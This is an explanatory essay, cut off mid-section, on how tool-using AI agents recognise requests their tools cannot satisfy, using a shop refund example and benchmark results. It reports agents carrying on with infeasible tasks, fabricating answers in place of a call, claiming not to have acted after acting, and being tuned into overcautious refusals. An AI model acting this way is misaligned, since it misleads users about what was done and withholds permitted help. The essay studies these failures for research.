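# How tool-using AI agents should recognise and reject requests their tools cannot satisfy

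## What an unsatisfiable request is and what the agent should do with it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a user. It acts through tools, which are functions that look up a record, send an email, book a flight or move money. The functions an agent may call for a given request make up its tool set. Developers usually choose that set without knowing everything users will ask for, so users sometimes make requests that no tool or combination of tools in the set can satisfy. Researchers call such requests infeasible, irrelevant or out-of-scope; the plainest name is unsatisfiable. The agent should reject them by withholding the action and telling the user that the available tools cannot do the job.

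Agents often go ahead with requests they should reject. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed tools that a set of tasks depended on and gave the tasks to nine models, each working as a single agent. The best model, GPT-5.5, went ahead with 23.5% of the tasks, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, with 73.9%. To lower these rates, developers can rely on better judgement in the model or build the rejection into the software around it.

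### The tool-calling loop

The language model at the centre of an agent, its backbone model, produces only text. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers, puts it. The application, ordinary code that surrounds the model, does the running. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same loop, in five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a set of parameters, the inputs it takes.
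2. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured piece of output that names a tool and fills in its parameters.
3. The application reads the call and runs the function.
4. The application sends the function's output back to the model along with the conversation so far.
5. The model writes its final answer or emits another call, and in that case the loop returns to step 3.

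The model receives a tool's description, its parameters and any results returned so far, but not the code behind it, so a vague description leaves it unclear what the tool can do. The application can stop a bad call because nothing happens in the outside world before step 3. By default the model can answer in text at step 2, but Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* also documents a setting that requires a tool call, which removes the model's simplest way to reject a request.

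### When no sequence of calls reaches the goal

An online shop's support agent might have two tools. `get_order` returns the items, price and delivery status of an order, and `transfer_funds` sends money from the shop's bank account to any account. A customer writes that a 60-euro lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. At this shop, a refund means reversing the original card payment and marking the order as refunded, and neither tool can do that.

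More formally, let *T* be the tool set, *g* the goal, and *s*₀ the state of the world when the request arrives (the shop's records, the bank balances). A plan is a finite sequence of calls *t*₁(*p*₁), …, *t*ₙ(*p*ₙ), where each *t*ᵢ is in *T* and each *p*ᵢ is any input that tool accepts. The request is unsatisfiable if no plan leads from *s*₀ to a state in which *g* holds. If the user wants information, *g* is a correct answer that the agent has grounds for, and the plan may be empty, since the model can answer some questions without any call. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering eight situations in which an agent should hold back, defines insufficient tool capability in nearly the same way, as the tools being unable to achieve the goal with any parameters or order of calls.

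Whether the request is satisfiable depends on *g*. If the customer would be happy with 60 euros by any route, `transfer_funds` can satisfy it. If the goal also includes reversing the charge and closing the order, the transfer achieves only the part the customer can see. The order stays open, and someone may refund it a second time. Customers don't say which they mean, so the agent has to know what a refund involves in this shop.

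*T* can include tools that aren't in the list the model first receives. OpenAI lets developers hold back rarely used tools, such as a refund tool, and have the model search for them when it needs them. In such a system, *T* includes everything the search can load, so the agent should search before rejecting a request.

The definition is also hard to verify because it covers every possible plan, so Cheng and colleagues approximate it. They had three strong models solve ordinary tasks, found the set *C* of tools used in every successful run, and removed it, leaving the agent with *T* \ *C*. Annotators then checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those were infeasible. In the rest, another tool could replace the missing one, so a small share of the attempts that the study counts as wrongly continuing were probably legitimate.

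A missing tool is harder to notice when the agent's other tools are related to the request. If the shop's agent had only a weather lookup and a calculator, it would have nothing resembling a refund tool. But it can find the order with `get_order` and write to the customer, and for the refund itself it has `transfer_funds`, which also moves money. The tool list as a whole therefore looks like a good match for the request. The gap shows only if the model works out the steps beforehand and looks for a tool for each. An agent that takes one step at a time will look up the order successfully and then find that `transfer_funds` is the only tool left to try.

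Some evidence suggests that longer chains of tool calls make it harder for agents to notice that a task is infeasible. Cheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continued on 29.4% of infeasible tasks from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, and on 99.1% of those from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines. They suggest that τ-bench's longer chains of dependent calls may explain the difference. However, they did not vary chain length on its own, and GPT-OSS-120B's rate was about 25% on both benchmarks, so I consider the explanation only plausible.

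### Cases that call for a different reply

Suppose the shop does have a refund tool, but the customer forgets to give an order number. The agent's tools can satisfy the request once it has that number, so it should ask for it. Anthropic warns that its Opus models are much more likely to ask for a missing parameter, while its Sonnet models may guess one, such as New York when a weather question names no city.

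A customer who asks what a chargeback is needs an answer but no tool, so an empty plan works. Benchmarks sometimes group this case with unsatisfiable requests, because the agent should make no tool calls in either. *FunctionChat-Bench* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a test of tool use in Korean dialogues, has a single category, "relevance detection", for replies to general chat and replies to requests outside the available functions. An agent can pass the zero-calls part of such a test without telling a user what it can't do.

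Tools also break. If the payment service is down, the refund tool returns an error and the agent should report it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which the model apologises for an unavailable weather service and suggests trying again later. That suggestion makes sense during an outage but doesn't help a customer whose agent has no refund tool. Liu and colleagues count a failure as a reason to stop only if the remaining tools offer no safe workaround. If forwarding an email fails but reading and sending still work, for example, the agent should read the email and send its contents in a new message.

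Finally, a user may ask the agent to refund a stranger's order to the user's own account. The agent should refuse whether or not it has the tools to do this. Researchers mostly study such refusals separately, with benchmarks of harmful requests.

One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine giving the agent a working refund tool. The agent could then refund the customer with the broken lamp, but the other cases would not change. One request would still lack an order number, the question about chargebacks would still need no tool, the payment service would still be down, and the fraudulent request would still be an attempt at fraud.

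### What a good rejection contains

A good rejection has no side effects. Liu and colleagues' definition requires the agent to end with an explicit refusal or a question to the user, without having executed any critical action, meaning a call that makes the change the task was about. The agent may look up the order first, because reading changes nothing, but it must not send the 60 euros and then apologise. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) single out transferring money and deleting data as actions an agent cannot undo.

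Both parts of that definition matter. Liu and colleagues found that, across all situations where the agents should have held back, 17.8% of runs ended with no harmful action but also no clear statement that the agent had declined. The user may then assume the job is done. In another 2.6% of runs, the agent acted and then told the user it had not.

The message should also name the missing capability and offer a next step. "I can't help with that" leaves the customer wondering whether the problem is the order, the amount or the shop's policy. For the broken lamp, the agent could write, "I can see your order and the 60-euro payment, but I have no way to issue refunds. The returns team can issue one if you send them the order number."

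Such advice can count against an agent in testing. Cheng and colleagues required an explicit signal to stop, and they describe replies that only list outside services to try as over-helpful elaboration. It therefore seems wise to state the rejection before adding the suggestion. Stopping early also saves tokens, the units of text that a model processes. An agent that missed the gap and kept working until it failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as one that stopped, depending on the model.

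### Measuring the two kinds of error

An agent can go wrong by continuing when it should stop or by stopping when it should continue. The false continue rate, which Cheng and colleagues introduced, is the share of unsatisfiable requests on which the agent carries on:

false continue rate = P(agent continues | request is unsatisfiable)

The false rejection rate covers the opposite mistake:

false rejection rate = P(agent declines | request is satisfiable)

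The main measure in AgentAbstain is paired accuracy. Each task comes in two versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the refund tool is present. The agent should act on one version and decline the other, and paired accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which it does both.

Take 100 invented requests, made up of 50 such pairs, and three agents:

| Agent | Wrongly continues (of 50) | Wrongly declines (of 50) | False continue rate | False rejection rate | Pairs fully right (of 50) | Paired accuracy |
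|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects | 0 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Always acts | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Judges each case | 10 | 5 | 20% | 10% | 35 | 70% |

An agent that rejects every request has a perfect false continue rate but helps no one, and its paired accuracy is zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* gets both halves of a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The two error rates do not fully determine paired accuracy. In the table, the third agent's 15 mistakes fall in 15 different pairs. If its five wrongful rejections had fallen in pairs it had already got wrong, its paired accuracy would have been 80% with the same error rates.

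Cheng and colleagues report the success rate on the original, solvable tasks alongside the false continue rate, but the success rate does not distinguish tasks the agent wrongly declined from tasks it attempted and failed. Paired accuracy has a milder version of this problem, because an agent that fails the solvable task gets no credit for the pair, however good its judgement. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent declines correctly among the pairs whose solvable task it completed.

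### Out-of-scope requests before agents

Dialogue systems faced this problem before tool-using agents did. They sorted each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or sending a text, and needed a fallback reply for anything else. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this, now known as CLINC150, with 22,500 queries covering 150 intents and 1,200 that fit none of them. The best classifier sorted about 96% of the in-scope queries correctly, but no system caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones. Larson and colleagues cared more about those misses than about needless fallbacks, because a miss gives the user a completely wrong response, while a fallback only prompts another try. Language models have since narrowed the gap. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned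 NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the list of intents, caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries, against 58.1% for a classifier trained on the data, though it was less accurate on in-scope queries (89.2% against 96.0%). On a new application's intents, the trained classifier scored zero and the language model 93.9%, which matters for agents because their tool sets also change from one deployment to the next. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) notes that the APIs a dialogue system can reach help determine its scope, and reports that a longer list of intents hurts out-of-scope detection more than in-scope accuracy. An agent's task is harder in one respect, because tools can be combined to satisfy a request that no single tool could, whereas intents are separate labels.

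### Where a rejection can come from

Larson and colleagues tried three ways of catching out-of-scope queries. They trained the classifier with an extra "none of these" class, set a threshold on its confidence, and put a separate classifier in front of it to decide whether a query was in scope. Agent developers now face a similar choice about who or what should reject requests.

The backbone model can reject a request by writing to the customer at step 2 of the loop instead of emitting a call. A rejection mechanism can also do so. This is a component or fixed step that the model cannot choose to skip, and it can stop a request before the model handles it or a call before the application runs it. In the shop, a rule might block `transfer_funds` whenever the customer has asked for a refund. A mechanism may still use evidence from the model. Ye and colleagues test confidence scores that an application's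 code could use to decide which calls to withhold. Some of these scores are computed from the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its own call.

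## The case for leaving rejection to the model

A rule that blocks `transfer_funds` whenever a customer has asked for a refund would handle the broken lamp case. It would miss the customer who writes "I want my 60 euros back", unless the developer had thought of that wording too. It would also block a legitimate transfer if a customer who asked for a refund last week now wants the 20-euro prize they won in the shop's raffle. To get these cases right, the rule would have to capture what the customer means and what a transfer does in this shop. The developer could replace the rule with a second language model that reads the request and the tool list and returns a verdict. But there seems to be little reason to add one, because it would need much the same understanding as the backbone model, which already has to work out what each tool does to pick one.

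Researchers who train models to decline requests seldom argue that rejection should be left to the model, but their method assumes that a model can learn to judge when its tools can't satisfy a request. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) gives the example of a model that can query a database of student records and is asked for the students' grades. The request and the tool concern the same subject, so recognising the mismatch requires knowing what the database holds.

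Combinations of tools make the judgement harder still. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) in which the benchmark withholds a function the agent needs. If the missing function is `mv`, which moves a file, an agent can copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. When Liu and Han replayed such attempts in the benchmark's sandbox, 14% to 24% of those they could compare, depending on the model, ended in the same state as the reference solution. A component that rejected every request whose usual function was missing would have stopped those attempts too. Most did not reach that state, however, so it is still necessary to judge which workarounds will succeed.

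The backbone model also reads the whole conversation. When Liu and Han checked 231 test items by hand, they found eight in which the supposedly missing information was available. In one, the user had stated the value earlier, and in another, the withheld user ID belonged to the account that was already logged in. Acting was correct in those cases, and a component that processed only the latest message would have got them wrong.

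A developer can add or remove a tool without changing the model, because the model reads the current tool list with each request. By contrast, the trained intent classifier that Rodrigues and Vas tested failed completely on a new application.

Finally, the model can tell the user what is missing. Lee and colleagues argue that tool use requires good messages as well as correct calls, because the messages are what the user sees. Models often explain what is missing when they don't call a tool. Liu and Han used a language model to classify replies in which seven models had not called a tool. It judged that 86.5% of the replies asked for the missing information or reported the missing function, and that another 5% were written as if the task were done or the missing value were known.

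### Teaching a model to decline

Models trained on ordinary tool-use data don't reliably learn to reject requests their tools can't satisfy. Ross and colleagues point out that most public training sets contain many examples in which the model calls a tool, and far fewer in which it has tools but calls none. Developers therefore add negative examples, in which the right response is to make no call, and fine-tune the model on them. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs.

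The usual test is the irrelevance category of the benchmark described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). In each item, the model receives a request and one or more functions, none of which can satisfy the request, and it passes if it makes no call. According to *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, the current version has 240 items written by the benchmark's developers and 884 "live" items contributed by users.

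Two projects from 2024 set the pattern for training, though newer models have long overtaken theirs. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, built a pipeline that generates function-calling examples and checks them by running the calls. They then made 8,000 negative examples out of the results in two ways:

- They removed tools that the correct answer used. A request for the weather in Palo Alto on a given date might come with only a house-price lookup.
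- They removed parameters that the correct answer used. The same request might come with a weather tool that accepts a city but no date.

In both cases the team replaced the answer with an empty call or a short explanation. In the second kind, the tool itself lacks something, so asking the user a question can't help, as it could if a customer had forgotten an order number. The team fine-tuned two DeepSeek-Coder models on the data. The larger one, xLAM-7B, scored 80.42% on irrelevance, compared with 57.08% for its base model. Accuracy across the whole benchmark rose from 40.41% to 85.65%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative examples, because xLAM-7B was also trained on tens of thousands of ordinary ones.

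The standings that Liu, Hoang and colleagues reproduce also show that an irrelevance score can mislead. In one configuration, Mistral Small scored 99.58% on irrelevance because it hardly ever produced a valid call, and it scored 2% on simple calls. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in newer models and advises readers to treat such scores as outliers. In the 2024 standings, Mistral Large scored 84.17% on irrelevance when it could choose whether to call a tool and 0% in a mode that forced it to call one.

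### Training for tool choice can weaken rejection

The first serious objection is that training a model to choose functions more accurately can make it worse at noticing when none fits. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in small models fine-tuned on the 60,000 examples that the APIGen team had released. The finding counts against the argument that choosing a tool and rejecting a request draw on the same understanding. So does an older result from Lee and colleagues, in which Solar-1-mini made the right call on 83.6% of single requests but passed only 13% of the turns that required it to decline or simply chat.

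The reply is that the training data taught the models to assume a suitable function exists. If the list always contains one, a model does well by picking the closest match. Lin and colleagues therefore took 7,500 of the training examples, removed the correct function from each list and replaced the answer with an empty one. They also swapped function and parameter names for random strings during training, so that the model had to read the descriptions instead of guessing from names.

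To find the best share of negatives, they fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on 10,000 examples with varying proportions of them. More negatives improved irrelevance detection but reduced calling accuracy, and about 10% gave the best overall result. They warn that other models and data may need a different share. On the September 2024 BFCL, their final 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.87% on irrelevance and 83.92% overall, while xLAM-7B scored 79.76% on irrelevance and 79.41% overall. The negatives therefore improved the balance between calling and declining but did not remove the conflict between them.

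Ross and colleagues made more progress by changing the training method. They had the language model Mixtral 8x22B write two variants of each original request. One left out a required value, so the right response was to ask for it. The other asked for something related that the tool could not provide, so the right response was to say so. Each of the 3,652 items in the test set offers four responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, a statement that the model can't fulfil the request, and a direct answer, which is always fabricated because every item requires a tool.

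Two Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models were trained in three ways. The baseline used existing tool-calling data. The second version added the new items as ordinary fine-tuning examples. The third used preference training, which shows the model a right and a wrong response to the same request and raises the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one. Half of the preference data paired correct calls with corrupted ones, to preserve the models' ability to call tools.

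| Model | Training | When2Call accuracy | Invents a tool when it has none | BFCL irrelevance | BFCL correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Baseline | 47.8% | 16% | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| 4B | Fine-tuning | 67.8% | 4.3% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| 4B | Preference | 69.1% | 1.9% | 77.4% | 54.0% |
| 8B | Baseline | 49.1% | 19% | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| 8B | Fine-tuning | 68.2% | 7.0% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B | Preference | 70.0% | 1.2% | 78.1% | 62.5% |

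Ordinary fine-tuning made both models too cautious, and each lost about five or six points on correct calls. With preference training, the 8B model more than doubled its irrelevance score without losing any points on calls, but the 4B model still lost almost four. The When2Call gains come partly from training on similar items, since the same pipeline produced the training and test sets. The BFCL irrelevance gain is better evidence because that test has a different format and its mismatches are usually cruder.

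The share of refusals in the training data doesn't fully explain what goes wrong. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mix that included public tool-use data, and its accuracy on BFCL's standard calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. They traced the drop to stock refusals such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". Only 1,751 of the 20,977 training examples contained one, about 8%, less than the share that worked best for Hammer. After they removed these and capped other examples without a call, accuracy recovered to 84.8%, but the model then declined too seldom, with an irrelevance score of 75.0%.

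They fixed this by adding what they call near-miss declines to the training data. To make each one, they took a public request that the model should answer with a call, and replaced all the tools supplied with it with one to three others on a similar topic. They then gave this to the original model, before any fine-tuning, and kept the example only if that model declined, using its reply as the training target. With 1,500 of these examples, irrelevance detection rose to 89.6%, level with the original model, and average BFCL accuracy was 70.0%, slightly above the original model's 68.7%.

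This result is probably the best support for the reply. The original model could already detect when the tools didn't fit the request, but fine-tuning had suppressed this behaviour. Training on the original model's own correct answers restored it. The same method can't teach a model to detect gaps that the original model misses, because it discards every case the original model gets wrong.

In another version, Kovalenko and Redchych removed the needed tool from a tenth of their simulated office tasks. The model learned to decline when an office tool was absent, but not when a request was unrelated to the tools on offer. They conclude that a model learns the particular cue in its examples rather than a general rule about declining. The near-miss examples also made the model less reliable at asking for confirmation before irreversible actions. The shop's agent could therefore correctly decline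 a refund and then send a legitimate transfer without checking the amount.

Tool training can still make a model worse at rejecting requests. Training on *TOUMAII* (2026), a set of 4.5 million preference pairs for tool calling, lowered the irrelevance score of IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, which measures how often it makes no call when no function is suitable. The score fell from 75.97% to between 65.75% and 69.23%, depending on which 50,000 pairs were used. The model's score for making a call when a suitable function exists rose from 81.25% to 87.5%, but EvalScope lists only 16 such items, so the rise represents one item. With a second preference dataset in the same comparison, the irrelevance score was between 75.03% and 77.89%. Tool training therefore doesn't have to damage rejection, but anyone who fine-tunes a model for new tools should measure its rejections again afterwards.

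### The missing-function score

BFCL has a second category that looks closer to an agent's real situation. Its 200 conversations run over several turns in simulated systems such as a file store or a trading account. Each is a copy of an ordinary conversation, except that on one turn the tool list lacks a function the request needs. The function is added on the next turn. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues, 2026), which translates BFCL into Arabic, describes the category as a test of whether the model handles the absence gracefully.

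The official score doesn't measure whether a model recognises that a function is missing. Liu and Han read the scoring code and found that it skips the turn with the missing function because the reference solution for that turn is empty. The benchmark's maintainers checked the turn for eight days in autumn 2024, then decided to assess only whether the model performs correctly once it has the function. A model therefore gets no credit for reporting the missing function, and it loses points for improvising only if the damage shows up later.

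*PROOF-Gen* (2026), a method for training small models on optimised data, raised missing-function accuracy from 0.0% to 15.6% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 11.7% to 31.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The paper describes this category as one where the model must recognise that a function is unavailable. But the scoring code never checks the turn where the function is missing, so the gains could come entirely from better performance on the other turns.

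Liu and Han rescored the conversations to measure the decision itself. They matched each turn that had something missing with the same turn in the complete conversation, and recorded whether the model attempted a call that would change the simulated world, such as placing an order. Looking something up did not count. This gave 223 pairs, 116 with a missing function and 107 with a missing value that the model should have asked for. Decision accuracy is the average of the two rates:

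decision accuracy = ½ · [P(attempts the call | nothing is missing) + P(makes no attempt | something is missing)]

A model that always acts and one that never acts both score 50%. If not acting counts as a rejection, the score equals one minus the average of the false rejection rate and the false continue rate.

| Model | Acts when nothing is missing | Holds back when something is missing | Decision accuracy | Official score, same items |
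|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% | 52.0% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded, ranked first of seven models on deciding whether to go ahead, but sixth on the official score. It also ranked first on the missing-function pairs alone. Still, it went ahead on 22% of the turns where something was missing, and every other model did so on about a third or more. Anyone who would leave rejection to the model has to explain those failures.

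Part of the explanation is that models differ in how readily they act, which a developer can adjust. Liu and Han added one sentence to gemma-4-31B's instructions telling it to ask before guessing. The model then held back on 70.9% of incomplete turns, up from 59.2%, and acted on 95.1% of complete turns, down from 97.8%. Decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 7.1. They infer that the model's failures come at least partly from calibration rather than a fixed limit on its ability.

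In the opposite experiment, an instruction to act without asking made GPT-5.4 attempt more calls on both complete and incomplete turns. Its decision accuracy did not detectably change, but its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. A company that tunes its model to climb this leaderboard is training it to attempt calls even when a request is incomplete. On this view, today's false continue rates reflect what developers have been rewarding as much as what models can judge. But the same result means that a careless line in a system prompt can undo good behaviour, and a rule in the application's code doesn't have that weakness.

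### Paying for a correct rejection

If the incentives cause the problem, the obvious remedy is to change them. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each of a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a success earns 1 and everything else earns 0. An attempt with probability *q* of success then earns *q* on average, while a refusal earns 0, so attempting is never worse than refusing, even when the request is hopeless.

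*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) addresses this problem for reasoning tasks, where a model may keep reasoning towards a wrong answer. It scores a refusal at 0 and a wrong answer at −1. If a correct answer scores 1 and the model has probability *q* of success, an attempt has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, so the model does better by refusing whenever *q* is below one half. An unsatisfiable request has *q* = 0, so an attempt scores −1.

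Changing the scores to favour refusal isn't enough if the model never refuses during training, because it then never receives the better score. *Knowing When to Quit* addresses this by replacing the ending of each failed attempt with a refusal while keeping the reasoning that came before. The model trains on both versions, so the two can be compared. The method should suit tool use, since a log of failed calls would provide similar attempts to edit, but the paper's evidence covers only reasoning problems.

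*Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover when tools fail, includes episodes that the agent cannot complete but gives no reward for recognising them. An agent that leaves an episode unfinished receives up to 0.3 points, depending on the share of required actions it performed, so one that stops at once receives less than one that carries out half of those actions. The paper acknowledges this and attributes any learned stopping to other parts of the training.

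The training data in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) includes examples where the model should make no tool calls, and the model receives a reward of 1.0 for making none and 0.0 otherwise. This is the incentive this view calls for, but the reward does not depend on what the model writes instead, so inventing an order status is rewarded as much as admitting that it cannot help. This is a practical risk, because Ross and colleagues found that Qwen and xLAM models often avoided the wrong tool call but then made up an answer or asked the user for more information instead of admitting that they could not help.

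## The case for a separate rejection mechanism

Training can teach a model to decline requests, but later training or a careless line in a system prompt can undo this. A mechanism in the application's code stays the same when the developer retrains or replaces the model or rewrites its instructions. For example, if a shop's code holds every transfer above 50 euros until an employee approves it, the rule works whichever model proposes the transfer.

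A developer can also test a mechanism without running the agent. The shop could label 1,000 past requests as satisfiable or not, run them through the mechanism, and count both kinds of error without moving any money. The mechanism can also log each decision with the score or rule behind it. If a customer complains about a refusal, the developer can find and correct the check responsible. Correcting a model's judgement requires more training or new instructions, either of which can change how it handles other requests.

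Many mechanisms produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the score leads to a rejection. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes how to set this threshold to control the share of wrong answers among those the system lets through. The method uses scores and errors on held-out examples, which were not used in training. It is for ordinary answers, but a developer could apply it to tool calls. Such guarantees depend on future cases resembling the held-out ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes thresholds on held-out data, and it claims no guarantee if the data shift.

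Tool sets make such shifts likely. Let *u* be the share of requests that are unsatisfiable, *FC* the false continue rate and *FR* the false rejection rate. Among the requests that a mechanism lets through, the unsatisfiable share is

*u* · *FC* / [*u* · *FC* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *FR*)]

If the shop's rejection mechanism accepts 20% of unsatisfiable requests (*FC*) and rejects 10% of satisfiable ones (*FR*), and 5% of all requests are unsatisfiable (*u*), then 1.2% of the requests it accepts are unsatisfiable. If the shop then withdraws its refund tool and *u* rises to 30%, that share rises to 8.7%, although the error rates stay the same. The developer has to measure this share again whenever the tools or the customers change.

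Existing rejection mechanisms differ in how closely they are tied to the model. Those most closely tied to it can use more of what it has computed about the request, but the developer has to rebuild or recalibrate them for each new model.

### Rejection as an explicit option

Two projects from 2024 let models turn down a tool by choosing a named option. *Toolken+* (Yakovlev, Nikolenko and Bout, 2024) extends ToolkenGPT, which adds one token to the model's vocabulary for each tool. When the model produces a tool's token, the system has it fill in that tool's inputs. ToolkenGPT called tools too often, so Toolken+ adds a second step in which the model uses the text so far to rank the most likely tools alongside a "Reject" option. If "Reject" ranks first, the model goes back to writing text.

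The team tested Reject by itself on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the four arithmetic operations as tools. Reject raised Vicuna-7B's share of correct answers from 16.9% to 18.8%, and three other models gained between 0.7 and 1.1 points. All of these problems were solvable. In one, ToolkenGPT divided 9 by 2/3 when it should have multiplied, while Toolken+ rejected the tool and the model found the answer in text. In the broken lamp example, going back to text could produce an honest "I can't issue refunds" or a false "Your refund is on its way", and Toolken+ doesn't check which one the model writes.

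Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, addressed the problem of missing tools more directly. They trained models to use two extra actions, "ChangeTools" when the tools don't suit the task and "TalkToUser" when the user has left out a value. Of 10,000 training tasks, they left 4,000 unchanged, swapped in unsuitable tools in 3,000 and removed needed values from another 3,000. They then used preference training to rank a correct call above either extra action, and either extra action above a hallucinated call.

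Their test combined 348 solvable tasks, the same 348 with unsuitable tools, and 262 with missing values. They measured the share of each task's calls that were hallucinated, which they define to include calls with invented inputs and pointless repeats as well as calls to unsuitable tools.

| Model | Hallucinated calls before | Hallucinated calls after |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% | 18.3% |
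| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2% | 17.6% |

A task with no calls counts as 0% on this measure, so a model can improve its score just by making fewer calls. ToolLLaMA's average did fall from 3.7 to 0.9 calls per task. But the share of tasks it completed without a hallucinated result rose from 62.5% to 69.1%, so the drop in calls wasn't simply due to abandoned tasks.

A named action such as ChangeTools is more practical than a sentence of text because the application's code can recognise it and then log it, search for other tools or pass the case to a person. However, the model still chooses whether to produce the action, so it won't reject the request if it mistakes `transfer_funds` for a refund tool.

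### Reading the model's internal state

While a model processes a request, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The probe runs outside the model, so the model can't skip it.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a task needs a tool. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has tasks that range from adding 20 and 20 to looking up invented historical events. They made each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed. For each of six models, they trained a probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. The probe read the model's hidden states before the model wrote anything.

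The probes reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.89 to 0.96. Here, AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool higher than a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Uninformative scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ones would give 1.

Probe&Prefill turns the probe's prediction into behaviour by writing the opening of the model's reply. If the probe's score falls below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins with a sentence saying that a tool is needed. Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. This comparison supports the view that a mechanism can control a decision more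 precisely than an instruction. However, the Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence, and the researchers regained control only by also forcing the output format.

A request can need a tool that the agent doesn't have. Every When2Tool task comes with the right tool, so the probe never has to detect that one is missing. The customer with the broken lamp needs a tool, because the model can't return the money by writing text. A perfect probe would therefore give this request a high score, and Probe&Prefill would start the reply by stating that the model needs to use a tool. With only `get_order` and `transfer_funds` available, that opening makes the wrong transfer more likely.

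A probe can also predict what kind of capability a request needs. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by whether the answer needs outside information, whether the agent has to process that information, and whether the request changes anything in the world. Across four models, probes got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of test requests. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 to 24 points on requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the answer.

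These probes read the request but not the tool set, so the developer has to write code that compares the two. If the shop's agent had only `get_order`, which only reads, a simple rule could reject any request to change something. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe correctly identified whether a request would change something 99.2% of the time. Once the shop adds `transfer_funds`, the rule has to allow requests for changes, so it also lets the refund request through.

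Other probes read the hidden state after the model has written a call, and predict whether the call is wrong. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested such probes on 18 models with BFCL tasks. AUROCs were above 0.80 for most models, and about 0.06 higher on average for larger ones. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others, often with an AUROC above 0.75, which gives some hope that they would flag a call to a near-miss tool. But the study doesn't test this, because its tasks came from parts of BFCL in which a suitable function is always available.

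Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, can raise many false alarms. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026), a probe caught more bad calls than methods that compare several sampled calls, but more of its alarms were false. Probes need access to the model's internals, so a team that rents a closed model can't use one, and a team that changes models has to train a new probe.

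### Confidence in a finished call

Another source of evidence is the probability that the model gave to each token of its call. The best of the simple scores that Ye and colleagues tested adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

uncertainty = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

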